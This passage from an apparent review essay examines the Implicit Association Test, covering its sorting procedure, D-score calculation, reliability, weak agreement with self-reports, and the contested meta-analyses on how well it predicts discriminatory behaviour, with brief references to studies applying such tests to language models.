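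The argument from shared weights is sounder, though it does not rule out two processes. A person's quick and considered responses come from the same brain, and the same weights could also contain partly separate mechanisms for sorting words and for stating opinions. The argument does establish that a gap like Gemma's is not by itself evidence for two processes. Evidence from inside the model would be more informative. If strengthening the contribution of fine-tuning, as Nuti and colleagues did, changed a model's ratings but not its word choices, the two tasks would depend on training in different ways. The MODE model would then fit better than the theory of dual attitudes, because there would be a single learned association whose effect fine-tuning suppresses in one kind of answer but not the other.

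## What the Implicit Association Test measures

The IAT is the most widely used implicit measure, and researchers have based several tests of bias in language models on it. A participant sorts words or pictures with two computer keys for five to ten minutes, and the test produces a single score. Psychologists largely agree on how to calculate the score but disagree about what it means.

### The sorting task

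*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the test with a thought experiment. Faces and names appear in turn, and you have to say "hello" to the male ones and "goodbye" to the female ones. This is easy. Then the rule for names reverses, so you say "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. You would now have to slow down to avoid mistakes, because you already link male names with male faces. How much you slow down indicates how strong the link is.

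The test replaces the spoken words with a left and a right key. In one of the original experiments, students sorted first names typical of Black or White Americans, along with pleasant words such as "lucky" and unpleasant ones such as "poison". There were five steps:

| Step | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black names | White names |
| 2 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | Black names, pleasant words | White names, unpleasant words |
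| 4 | White names | Black names |
| 5 | White names, pleasant words | Black names, unpleasant words |

Participants learn the rules in steps 1, 2 and 4. The score comes from the difference in their speed between steps 3 and 5, where names and words alternate. Being faster in step 5 is usually taken to show an implicit preference for White people over Black people. Half the participants do the two pairings in the opposite order, because the order affects the score. The current standard version splits each combined step into 20 practice trials and 40 test trials, making seven blocks.

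The first experiment compared flowers with insects, and musical instruments with weapons. Its 32 students were faster when flowers or instruments, rather than insects or weapons, shared a key with pleasant words. The average difference was 223 milliseconds if they did the flower or instrument pairing first and 129 if they did it second. In the second experiment, Korean American and Japanese American students were each faster when surnames from their own group shared a key with pleasant words. The difference was larger for students who had more family and friends from their group and knew its language better. This is good evidence that the test measures something real about people, because the scores varied with social ties and language knowledge that the researchers could check independently.

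The third experiment used Black and White names. Its 26 White students were 179 milliseconds faster on average when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. On rating scales, 19 of them reported no preference or a preference for Black people, but 18 of those 19 were still faster with the White-pleasant pairing. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that familiarity could also explain the result, since the students probably knew the White names better and people tend to like what is familiar.

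The score is also relative. People could sort faster when flowers go with pleasant words because they like flowers or because they dislike insects, and the standard test cannot separate the two.

### The D score

The 1998 scoring rule compared average response times, after a logarithmic transformation to reduce the influence of very slow responses. People who respond slowly in general, as older people tend to, also show larger differences between conditions, so the rule can make a slow participant look more biased than a fast one with the same associations.

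Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared alternative rules on data from a public website where visitors had completed about 1.2 million tests. The rule they recommended, the D score, divides the difference by the person's own variability:

D = (M₂ − M₁) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the person's mean response times in the two combined tasks, and SD is the standard deviation of all the times from both tasks. Suppose someone takes 500, 700, 800 and 1,000 milliseconds on four trials when flowers and pleasant words share a key, and 600, 800, 900 and 1,100 when insects and pleasant words share one. (A real test has many more trials.) The means are 750 and 850, a difference of 100. The overall mean is 800, and the squared deviations of the eight times from it add up to 280,000. Dividing by 7 gives 40,000, and the square root of that is the SD,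 200. So D is 100 / 200, or 0.5.

If a person's difference is 100 milliseconds and their standard deviation is 200, D is 0.5. Someone who took twice as long on every trial would have a difference of 200 and a standard deviation of 400, so D would be the same. The standard deviation covers both tasks and so includes the gap between them, which keeps D between −2 and 2.

The calculation also has to account for mistakes and careless responding. In *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, Brian Nosek (2005) replaced the time on each error trial with the block's mean plus 600 milliseconds, discarded responses faster than 400 milliseconds, and excluded anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds.

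One of the two main reasons Greenwald and colleagues chose D was that it correlated more strongly with self-reported attitudes, even though the test is meant to reveal what people do not say. They justify this criterion by comparison with height and weight, which are different things but should correlate more strongly when height is measured with a more precise ruler. The argument assumes that association strength contributes to both the IAT and self-reports, so it would fail if the two measured wholly unrelated attitudes.

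### Reliability

The IAT is fairly consistent within a single sitting. Researchers check this by scoring two portions of the test separately and comparing the scores. In a review, *What moderates implicit–explicit consistency?*, Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues (2005) put the IAT's internal consistency at 0.7 to 0.9, far higher than that of some other implicit measures, which can be close to zero. Nosek reported a correlation of 0.68 between two halves of the test.

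Scores agree less well when people retake the test later. Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, ran two studies in which people took matched implicit and explicit measures twice, one to two months apart. The average retest correlation was 0.54 for the implicit measures and 0.75 for the explicit ones, although the two kinds of measure had similar internal consistency. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) point out that researchers originally assumed implicit measures assessed stable differences between people, based on durable associations in memory. On that assumption, the implicit measures should have had the higher retest correlation.

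If internal consistency is 0.8 for both kinds of measure, these correlations imply, on a simple model, that about 54% of the variation in implicit scores comes from stable differences between people, 26% from something that lasts through the session but is gone a month or two later, and 20% from noise. For explicit scores, the shares are 75%, 5% and 20%. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores above the median on the implicit measure has about a 68% chance of doing so again, compared with 77% on the explicit measure and 50% by chance. A single implicit score is therefore a poor basis for telling someone how biased they are.

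Some of the instability is measurement error. In *Implicit attitude measures*, Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001) tested people's racial attitudes four times, two weeks apart. After they corrected for inconsistency between items, the attitudes looked more stable. But in the 2017 studies, implicit and explicit scores were about equally consistent within a session, so this kind of error cannot easily explain why the implicit scores were less stable. The temporary 26%, which is central to the dispute over what the test measures, needs another explanation.

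### Agreement with what people say

In two of the three 1998 experiments, IAT scores barely correlated with questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.14 for race and 0.19 for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, where people have little reason to hide their views. The researchers suggested that the second figure might be low because nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects, which leaves little variation to correlate. In the other experiment, Korean American and Japanese American students' scores correlated more strongly with how warmly they rated the two groups (0.59) and with measures of their ties to each group (0.52 to 0.74), but hardly at all with a second set of attitude ratings (0.04).

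A meta-analysis of 126 studies by Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005) found an average correlation of 0.24 between IAT scores and questionnaire answers. About half of the variation between studies came from identifiable differences between them. The correlation was higher when people answered the questionnaire spontaneously, and when the two measures matched more closely in content. For instance, a question about how warmly someone feels towards Black and White people is closer to a race IAT than a question about discrimination policy is.

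Nosek used the same two measures for 57 pairs of things, from Coke and Pepsi to creationism and evolution. Some 6,800 volunteers took IATs online and rated how warmly they felt towards each item. The correlation averaged 0.36 but varied widely by topic. It was 0.70 for the pro-choice and pro-life positions on abortion, 0.66 for Al Gore and George Bush, 0.33 for African and European Americans, 0.26 for young and old people, and 0.10 for thin and fat people. Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues suggest that the meta-analysis produced a lower average partly because laboratory researchers tend to study topics where they expect a mismatch.

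Four characteristics of people's attitudes helped explain the differences. The two measures agreed better when people thought the topic was important, knew it well and thought about it often. They also agreed better when liking one side implied disliking the other, as with gun rights and gun control, and when people believed that their own view differed from the average person's. They agreed slightly less among people who wanted to avoid appearing negative. These are correlations, so they do not establish that thinking often about abortion, for example, makes the two measures agree better.

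Measurement error lowers all of these figures. When Nosek and Frederick Smyth reanalysed the 57 topics with a model that accounts for it, the median correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.48. The two measures are clearly related but, for most topics, distinct.

### Does suppressing bias reverse the correlation?

If people with strong biases work hardest to hide them, they might overcorrect and report the least bias. The correlation between the IAT and self-reports would then be negative. Kocielnik and colleagues rely on this idea when they treat a negative correlation in language models as the expected result. They state that the human correlation is "often negative when motivation to suppress is high", citing the 2005 meta-analysis and another by Frederick Oswald and colleagues.

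Neither meta-analysis supports a general reversal. The 2005 meta-analysis by Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues found a positive average correlation between IAT scores and self-reports, and could not even confirm that the correlation is reliably weaker for topics where people feel pressure to give an acceptable answer. Oswald and colleagues' meta-analysis is mainly about how IAT scores relate to discriminatory behaviour rather than to self-reports.

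Nosek's data allow a rough check on how far suppression could go. In his statistical model, when concern about appearances is average, a one-unit increase in D goes with a 1.87-point increase in stated preference. For a person at the top of the concern scale on emotions versus reason, the topic that aroused the most concern, the model's estimates imply a slope of about 0.94, which is half as steep but still positive. Only one of the 57 correlations was negative (−0.05, for women and men), and Nosek suspected that some participants thought the warmth question was about sexual attraction.

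For prejudice in particular, many studies find that implicit and explicit measures agree less among people strongly motivated to control prejudiced reactions. Some of these people may well overcorrect, but the studies usually find only a weaker correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues also asked models how firmly they intended to sort without bias, which is different from asking for a stated attitude. Their negative result in models therefore needs its own explanation.

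### Attitude, situation or method

On the original interpretation, the IAT measures an attitude that the person may be unwilling or unable to report. The results from the Korean American and Japanese American students support this, as does Cunningham and colleagues' finding that three implicit measures of racial attitudes shared a single factor. But all three measures depended on fast responses, and two were versions of the IAT, so the shared factor could be an attitude or could partly reflect the similar methods.

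Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg argued instead in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017) that a score mostly reflects which associations a person's situation has made easy to bring to mind at that moment. This would explain why the test is unreliable for individuals but gives steady averages for places such as cities and universities. An individual's score changes from week to week as their situation changes, but people in the same place share surroundings that change slowly.

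*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes the related view that people automatically learn what tends to occur together in their environment, whatever they believe about it. The paper cites computer models that learn word meanings from ordinary text and end up with associations resembling human IAT results. These models have no private attitudes to hide, so text alone must contain enough information to produce the associations. This doesn't show that differences between people have the same source.

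Vuletich and Payne (2019) tested the situational account by reanalysing an experiment on 18 university campuses. Brief interventions had reduced students' race IAT scores, but the effect had disappeared when they retook the test. Each campus returned to its earlier average, while individual students' scores fluctuated mostly at random. If the scores reflected stable personal attitudes, each student should have returned to roughly their own starting point.

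Paul Connor and Ellen Evers (2020) replied that measurement error would produce the same pattern. Averaging cancels errors, so a noisy measure of personal attitudes will also look unstable in individuals and stable in groups. Suppose differences between places account for 2% of the variation in people's scores. If researchers test 1,000 people in each place, then test another 1,000, the two sets of averages will correlate at about 0.95. With 100 people per place each time, the correlation is still 0.67. This holds whether the scores reflect situations or personal attitudes, so researchers cannot use stable averages to tell which explanation is right.

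Evidence from whole populations has the same problem. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, an analysis of 4.4 million tests that Americans took online, found that between 2007 and 2016 implicit attitudes became more neutral about sexual orientation, race and skin tone. They hardly changed for age and disability, and moved further from neutral for body weight. Gradual cultural change could have produced these trends directly, or by changing millions of people's personal attitudes.

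Experiments that change a person's situation are more informative. Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues describe one in which participants watched a video of Black Americans either in a gang-related setting or at an outdoor barbecue. Implicit and explicit measures of prejudice correlated only after the gang video. So context affects what these measures pick up, at least for a while. But there may still be lasting differences between people in what a given situation brings to mind, which is how Gawronski and Bodenhausen's theory would explain the result.

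Researchers also disagree about whether associations picked up from the culture distort IAT scores. Someone might know that their society looks down on a group without sharing that view. When Olson and Fazio replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "I like" and "I don't like", IAT scores matched self-reports more closely, which suggests that with the usual labels, knowledge of other people's opinions affects the scores. However, across more than 50 topics, Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen found that people's beliefs about what their culture values did not predict their scores once their own stated attitudes were taken into account.

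A more sceptical view is that much of the score comes from the method. In the first experiment in 1998, students' scores for flowers versus insects correlated at 0.58 with their scores for instruments versus weapons, but scores on either contrast correlated at only 0.19 with the students' own ratings of the same things. Something besides attitudes to flowers must have affected the flower test, and general response speed is an obvious candidate. In *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, Cai, Sriram and colleagues (2004) reanalysed data in which slower people had larger IAT effects, and found that switching to the D score removed the link with speed. Other problems with the method may remain.

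Ulrich Schimmack has made the most sustained case against the original interpretation. He argues that the test lacks discriminant validity, meaning evidence that it measures something other tests do not. In Replication Index's *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures* (2019), he reanalysed data from Cunningham and colleagues and concluded that the implicit and explicit measures reflected the same prejudice, both with a great deal of error. He also found that the underlying attitudes were stable over the study and showed no influence of context, which counts against the bias of crowds as well. In *The Implicit Association Test: A Method in Search of a Construct* (2021), he estimated that about 20% of the variation in race IAT scores reflects racial preferences, compared with 64% for political orientation.

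Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan replied that, in a larger dataset with many measures, models with separate factors for direct and indirect measures fitted better than models with a single factor. Benedek Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham replied that correlations between people are only part of the evidence, and that experiments on how scores respond to new information also bear on whether the IAT measures automatic processes. Both points are fair, but a separate factor for indirect measures could again come from their shared reliance on speed. Schimmack's critique weakens the claim that the test reveals a second, hidden attitude more than the claim that it measures attitudes at all. The IAT seems to be a noisy measure of preferences that people can often also report, with some influence from the situation and the method. It is still unclear how much of the remaining variation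 in scores reflects an attitude that only the IAT detects.

### Predicting one's own score

People can predict their own IAT results fairly well, which is evidence against the view that implicit attitudes are unconscious. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), Adam Hahn, Charles Judd, Holen Hirsh and Irene Blair asked participants to predict their results on five IATs about different social groups before taking them. The correlation between each person's five predictions and five scores was typically around 0.6, even though the usual questionnaires about the same groups agreed poorly with the IATs. Predictions were accurate whether the researchers described the test as revealing true attitudes or cultural associations, and whether or not participants had much experience with it.

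A high correlation of this kind does not require self-knowledge. Suppose the average D scores on the five tests are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0 and −0.2, and one participant scores 0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4. If this participant predicted the averages, those predictions would correlate with their scores at 0.82. Anyone who knew which groups their society favours could make similar predictions without introspection.

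Hahn and colleagues addressed the objection in their third study by accounting for how participants thought people in general would respond. Participants' predictions for themselves still tracked their own scores beyond what these general expectations explained. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi (2023) repeated the approach with thousands of people and a much wider range of topics, and again found that predictions tracked scores. In their analysis, inference from facts an outsider could observe, such as age or ethnicity, did not seem to explain all of the accuracy. If that is right, people have some privileged access to their implicit attitudes, meaning knowledge that an observer with the same outward information would lack. This access may be modest, since general knowledge of the culture still explains part of the accuracy.

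In *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, Gawronski (2019) concludes that there is no evidence that people are unaware of the mental contents behind their implicit biases. The weak correlation between IATs and questionnaires is not such evidence, because people can notice a reaction and still reject it. Ranganath, Smith and Nosek asked people separately about their "gut feelings" and their "actual feelings" towards gay and straight people. The reported gut feelings grouped statistically with the implicit measures, while the actual feelings formed a separate factor. Self-reports made under time pressure also grouped with the IAT, but unhurried ones did not. People could apparently report something close to what the IAT measures when asked about their gut feelings.

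"Implicit" therefore describes how a test obtains its answer, not whether the person is aware of the attitude. People may also be aware of a reaction without knowing its cause or effects. The viewers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment knew they disliked the teacher's accent but were wrong about why.

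## How well implicit measures predict what people do

People can be wrong about how a reaction affects them, so researchers look for its effects in what people do. They give participants an implicit measure, observe the same participants in another task and correlate the two. This correlation is called the measure's predictive validity. In 2001, Allen McConnell and Jill Leibold reported a correlation of 0.39 between a race IAT and how White students treated a Black and a White experimenter. Later estimates have been much lower (Replication Index).

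Most single studies are too small to be informative. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, found a median sample of 40 people, which is enough to reliably detect only correlations of 0.43 or more. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes 782 people. The debate has therefore centred on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and usually give larger ones more weight.

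### Three meta-analyses

Anthony Greenwald, Andrew Poehlman, Eric Uhlmann and Mahzarin Banaji published the first large meta-analysis in 2009. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) re-examined its studies of race and ethnicity and added newer ones. Kurdi and colleagues then covered behaviour towards all kinds of social groups, including women, gay people, old people and people with mental illnesses.

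| Meta-analysis | Behaviour covered | Reports | IAT correlation | Explicit correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, all studies | Nine areas, from shopping to race | 122 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 2009, race only | Between Black and White people | part of the 122 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race and ethnicity | 46 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | All social groups | 217 | 0.10 | 0.15 for attitudes, 0.08 for stereotypes |

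In the 2009 meta-analysis, explicit measures predicted better than the IAT in seven of the nine areas. Race was one of the two exceptions, and it attracted the most attention because this result suggested that the IAT could detect discrimination that people would not admit to. Oswald and colleagues found no such advantage. They also noted that the explicit measures in these studies predicted unusually badly. Two earlier meta-analyses of explicit prejudice and behaviour had found correlations of 0.24 and 0.26, close to the IAT's 0.24.

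Correlations vary widely around the average of 0.10 in the largest meta-analysis. Kurdi and colleagues estimate that 90% of true correlations lie between −0.14 and 0.32, so in some settings people with more biased scores may discriminate slightly less. When they allowed for measurement error, the IAT and explicit measures each improved predictions made with the other alone, with standardised effects of 0.14 and 0.11 respectively. Both figures are tentative because only a fifth of the studies reported how reliable their implicit measure was, and Kurdi and colleagues had to estimate the missing values statistically.

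Some study designs produced much higher correlations. Kurdi and colleagues selected 13 studies that focused on the link with behaviour, used a standard IAT or a close variant, used opposites such as "fat" and "thin" as the attributes, compared how people treated two groups, and matched the test closely to the behaviour. Their average correlation was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.54. It fell to 0.23, then 0.13, then 0.10 as the criteria were relaxed.

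A new study of the same design would probably find a correlation below 0.37. Kurdi and colleagues combined these features after finding that most of them went with higher correlations in the same data, and some of that pattern will be chance. They also judged a study's focus from its abstract, and researchers who happen to find a strong correlation are more likely to emphasize it there. However, unpublished studies had slightly higher correlations than published ones, so there was no sign that researchers were withholding weak results.

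### Why the first two estimates differ

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, compared the 2009 and 2013 datasets line by line. The 100 correlations that appeared in both averaged 0.26. Most of the difference between the datasets came from the correlations they did not share.

The 2009 team included a correlation only if there was reason, from theory or from the original researchers, to expect it to be positive. Oswald and colleagues included any correlation between an IAT and something that arguably measured discrimination. For example, one study gave people two IATs, the first measuring preference for White people over Black people and the second measuring association of Black people with athletics rather than academic work. It then asked them to judge a Black person's academic involvement.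 The 2009 team counted only the second IAT as a predictor of that judgement, while Oswald and colleagues counted both. The 52 correlations that the 2009 rule would have excluded averaged only 0.03.

The two teams also divided participants differently. For one set of studies, the 2009 team had 14 correlations averaging 0.14. Oswald and colleagues split the same data into smaller groups and got 38 correlations averaging 0.07. When Greenwald and colleagues applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data, the average correlation for race rose from 0.15 to 0.20, close to the original 0.24.

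Data errors played a smaller part. Oswald and colleagues list them in their supplement. They note, for instance, that the 2009 team had classified an experiment on Germans and a Turkish partner as a study of relations between Black and White people. Greenwald and colleagues reply that correcting them all would change little.

The right rule depends on what the average is for. If it is meant to test whether the IAT predicts what it should in theory, correlations that nobody expected to be positive should be left out. But researchers applying that rule could use hindsight to decide which correlations those were. The clearest examples are 33 correlations between race IATs and how people treated or judged White people only, which averaged −0.02. Greenwald and colleagues say that researchers do not usually expect such a correlation, but concede that this has "no strong theoretical basis". IAT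 scores are relative, so a high score could come from warmth towards White people, which should show in how someone treats a White person. Oswald and colleagues therefore had good reason to include these results, and a theory of what the IAT measures has to explain them.

Both sides had interests in the outcome. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit, the non-profit that runs the public IAT website, while Oswald, Mitchell and Tetlock consulted for a company that offers services on legal uses of prejudice research. Kurdi's team included Greenwald and Banaji, yet its overall average was the lowest of the three.

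### What a correlation of 0.15 means for one person

Suppose a race IAT correlates at 0.15 with how much worse people treat Black people than White people, which is about the figure Oswald and colleagues found for race. The scores would then account for a little over 2% of the variation in behaviour (0.15 squared). People who score one standard deviation above average should, on average, discriminate 0.15 standard deviations more than the average person.

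If both quantities follow bell curves, the chance that a person above the median on the test is also above the median on the behaviour is

1/2 + arcsin(0.15)/π ≈ 0.55

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Extreme cases are harder to pick out. Among people in the top tenth of scores, about 15% would be in the top tenth for discrimination, compared with 10% of people chosen at random. If an employer used the test to reject the highest-scoring tenth, about 85% of the people rejected would not be in the top tenth for discrimination.

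Measurement noise is part of the reason the observed correlations are low. If the IAT and the measure of behaviour each had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a correlation of 0.30 between the underlying quantities. This matters for theory, but an employer has only the observed score. Both sides caution against using the test to diagnose individuals. Greenwald and colleagues warn that doing so risks "undesirably high rates of erroneous classifications", and the Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?* notes that Nosek had cautioned against such use in 2012.

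Greenwald and colleagues argue that the 2% figure is too low. The correlation varies between studies, and squaring gives large values extra weight, so they estimate that implicit measures explain 4.4% of the variation in behaviour on average. But a forecaster could explain that much only by knowing in advance how strong the correlation would be in each setting. A forecaster who used the average correlation everywhere would still explain about 2%.

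### Small effects in large populations

The disagreement is about how much a small correlation matters when it applies to thousands of decisions. In a hypothetical example about police stops, Greenwald and colleagues suppose that officers' IAT scores correlate at 0.148 with how disproportionately they stop Black people, and they take the variation in stops from a 1999 report on New York City. If every officer scored one standard deviation below the mean instead of one above it, the difference between Black and White stops would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7% of all stops. With the 2009 correlation of 0.236, it would shrink by 15,908.

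A second argument is that small disadvantages add up when the same people face them repeatedly. Suppose members of one group have a 99% chance of passing each evaluation in a series, and members of another have a 98% chance. After 25 evaluations, 78% of the first group and 60% of the second will have passed every time, even though the correlation between group and outcome in any single evaluation is only 0.04.

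Greenwald and colleagues also cite the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, under which courts may look into possible discrimination if a protected group gets a favourable outcome less than 80% as often as another group. If the groups are equal in size and half of all applicants succeed, success rates of 44.4% and 55.6% meet this threshold, and the correlation between group and success is 0.11, smaller than the IAT's 0.15.

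Comparing these two correlations is misleading. The 0.11 relates applicants' success to their group, while the IAT's 0.15 relates managers' treatment of applicants to the managers' scores and doesn't measure the average level of discrimination. If every manager favoured White applicants to exactly the same degree, the gap in hiring could be enormous and the IAT correlation would be zero. The correlation could also be high with no overall gap, if half the managers favoured White applicants and half favoured Black applicants by the same amount, in line with their scores.

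An example from Kurdi and colleagues has the same problem. They imagine 5.7 million job openings, each with an equally qualified man and woman applying, and calculate that a correlation of 0.10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would give men 3.36 million jobs and women 2.34 million. Even if 0.10 were the correlation between an applicant's sex and getting the job, men would get closer to 3.1 million jobs and women 2.6 million. Kurdi and colleagues convert the correlation to an odds ratio of 1.44, which compares men's odds of being hired with women's, but then use it as the odds that the man is hired over the woman. Because one of the two must get the job, those odds are the square root of 1.44, or 1.2.

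The police example avoids this confusion because it starts from how much stops vary, but it depends on other assumptions. The variation is between 76 precincts, not individual officers, and the precincts also differ in crime and in where the city sends its officers. The example also works only if lower scores would cause officers to make fewer disproportionate stops. In their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015), Oswald and colleagues say that such thought experiments rest on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". They add that all the meta-analyses agree that IAT scores explain at most a small part of the variation in discrimination, even in controlled laboratory settings.

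Greenwald and colleagues are right that effects this small can matter. They cite a trial that researchers stopped early because aspirin had prevented enough heart attacks among male doctors, although the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.035. But that trial assigned aspirin at random and counted heart attacks, so nobody had to assume that the effect was real or that it mattered. Primbs and colleagues (2022) argue that calling any small effect in psychology consequential requires evidence, or at least reasoning that could turn out to be wrong. Otherwise the same defence would work for every small effect. Replication Index similarly objects that Greenwald advised researchers in 1975 to decide beforehand which effects are too close to zero to count, but nobody set such a limit for the IAT.

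Jussim, Careem and colleagues (2019), in *Do IAT Scores Explain Racial Gaps*, suggest starting with the size of a real gap between groups and asking how much of it IAT scores could explain. The answer depends on what else contributes to the gap, so this approach at least makes assumptions about other causes explicit.

### Does changing the score change behaviour?

A measure can predict behaviour without measuring its cause. IAT scores might predict discrimination because the associations they measure lead people to discriminate, or because the scores and the behaviour both reflect something else, such as people's neighbourhood or opinions they hold consciously. Experiments can help separate these possibilities by changing people's scores and checking whether their behaviour changes too.

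*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The measures covered racial attitudes, gender stereotypes, self-esteem and more, and the procedures ranged from showing videos of admirable Black people to threatening participants' self-esteem. Many procedures changed implicit scores, but usually by less than 0.30 standard deviations. The most effective ones linked concepts, gave people a goal or strained their mental resources.

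Forscher and colleagues describe the effects on behaviour as generally trivial, and changes in implicit scores did not account for the changes in behaviour or in explicit measures. This counts against any short training session that aims to reduce discrimination by reducing implicit bias.

The finding that shifting implicit scores produces only "trivial changes in behaviour" is weaker evidence against a causal link than it first appears. If the whole correlation of 0.15 were causal, a procedure that moved scores by 0.30 standard deviations should move behaviour by 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.045 standard deviations. Correcting for the IAT's unreliability might raise this to 0.09. An experiment would need more than 7,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.045 reliably. Trivial changes are therefore about what one would expect if implicit attitudes caused discrimination only as strongly as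 the correlations suggest. A large causal effect is much harder to reconcile with the data.

The procedures may also have changed scores without changing attitudes. For example, straining people's mental resources could alter how they perform the sorting task but not their associations. Most of the studies also tested brief procedures in a single session, and lasting changes in associations might have effects that a few minutes of training do not. In Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, Calvin Lai, one of the researchers, notes that the participants were mostly university students and says that the existing studies cannot separate the possible explanations.

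### Spontaneous and deliberate behaviour

If dual-process theories are right, implicit measures should predict spontaneous acts, such as blinking or sitting further away, and explicit measures should predict deliberate acts, such as what people say or whom they choose for a job. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

Two studies from 2002 provided the classic evidence that implicit measures and self-reports predict different kinds of behaviour. Jens Asendorpf, Rainer Banse and Daniel Mücke filmed people in a situation that made them shy. A shyness IAT predicted spontaneous signs such as tense posture, while people's ratings of their own shyness predicted behaviour they could control, such as how much they spoke. John Dovidio, Kerry Kawakami and Samuel Gaertner had White students talk to a Black and a White partner. Questionnaire answers predicted how friendly the students'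 words were, and a response-time measure predicted how friendly they seemed non-verbally.

The meta-analyses support only half of this pattern. Oswald and colleagues found that the IAT's correlation with subtle behaviour, such as posture and displays of emotion during a conversation, was 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. Correlations with deliberate acts were no lower, at 0.14 for choices and statements made when dealing with other people, and 0.13 for both judgements of other people and political preferences. The correlation with brain activity was much higher, at 0.42, but brain activity is not behaviour towards other people, and the figure came from eight small samples whose results varied widely.

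Kurdi and colleagues tested the idea more directly by having coders rate how far people could control each behaviour. The IAT's correlation with behaviour did not depend on control, and the IAT predicted some deliberate choices well, including votes and plans to take mathematics courses. Explicit measures did fit the theory, since their predicted correlation rose from 0.01 for hard-to-control behaviour to 0.16 for easy-to-control behaviour.

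Explicit measures predict deliberate behaviour better, but implicit measures have no general advantage with spontaneous behaviour. The MODE model can accommodate some of this, because people who can control their behaviour have the opportunity to think but may lack the motive. A voter, for example, has plenty of time but may see no reason to question a first reaction. Oswald and colleagues judged that they could not code motive reliably, because many studies neither measured nor varied it. The model could still be right, but the evidence does not support the simple rule people often draw from it, that implicit measures are better at predicting spontaneous behaviour and explicit measures are better at predicting deliberate behaviour.

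Kurdi and colleagues also found that the IAT predicted behaviour better in studies where it agreed more with explicit measures. This fits Greenwald and Banaji's 2017 proposal that implicit attitudes affect behaviour mainly by shaping what people consciously think. The same pattern would appear if both instruments were noisy measures of one attitude and some studies measured it better than others. Under either explanation, the IAT seems to be least useful when people's scores differ from what they say, which is when a hidden attitude would be most interesting.

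### Matching the measure to the behaviour

In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed a different explanation for weak predictions. According to their correspondence principle, a measure predicts behaviour best when both refer to the same action, target, context and time. Someone's attitude to "the environment" is a poor predictor of whether they will recycle bottles this week, because many other things affect that one act. It may better predict a total across dozens of green habits.

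Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) surveyed married women and found that more specific questions about their attitudes predicted their behaviour better. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated at 0.08 with whether the women used the pill over the next two years. The correlation was 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, 0.53 for attitudes to using it, and 0.57 for attitudes to using it in the next two years.

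By this standard, explicit measures in IAT research had little chance of predicting behaviour well. Jaccard was also on the 2013 team, which found too few questionnaires tailored to the behaviour being predicted to compare matched and unmatched ones. Some studies tried to predict verdicts of guilt from general feelings about an ethnic group or beliefs about its economic position. Asking whether people thought of the group as criminal would have been more relevant. The low explicit correlations of about 0.12 therefore reflect the choice of questions more than what people are able to report.

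The principle is less well supported for implicit measures. When coders who knew each study's results rated how well the IAT matched the behaviour, the predicted correlation between the two rose from 0.05 for poor matches to 0.14 for good ones. When Kurdi and colleagues instead used ratings from a coder who did not know the results, the link between match and correlation was no longer significant. For explicit measures, the blind coder's ratings showed a stronger link than those of the coders who knew the results.

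Prediction can also improve when researchers combine many people's scores. Kurdi and colleagues cite studies in which police used more lethal force against Black people in American regions with higher average implicit race bias. But regions differ in many other ways, and a correlation across regions need not hold across individuals.

The correspondence principle also explains the human benchmarks that Kocielnik and colleagues apply to language models, in which a broad personality trait rarely correlates with behaviour above 0.20 and a stated intention correlates at about 0.47. A trait question such as "Are you a considerate person?" specifies no action, target, context or time, whereas a stated intention can specify all four. By the earlier calculation, knowing that someone scores above the median on a trait measure gives a 56% chance of being right about their behaviour, compared with 66%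 for an intention measure and 55% for an IAT that correlates with behaviour at 0.15.

The correlation of 0.47 may somewhat overstate how well intentions predict behaviour, since many of these studies also rely on people to report what they did, and people like to appear consistent. But experiments have shown that changing people's intentions changes their behaviour, and they have not shown the same for implicit measures. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

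## Tests of implicit bias in language models

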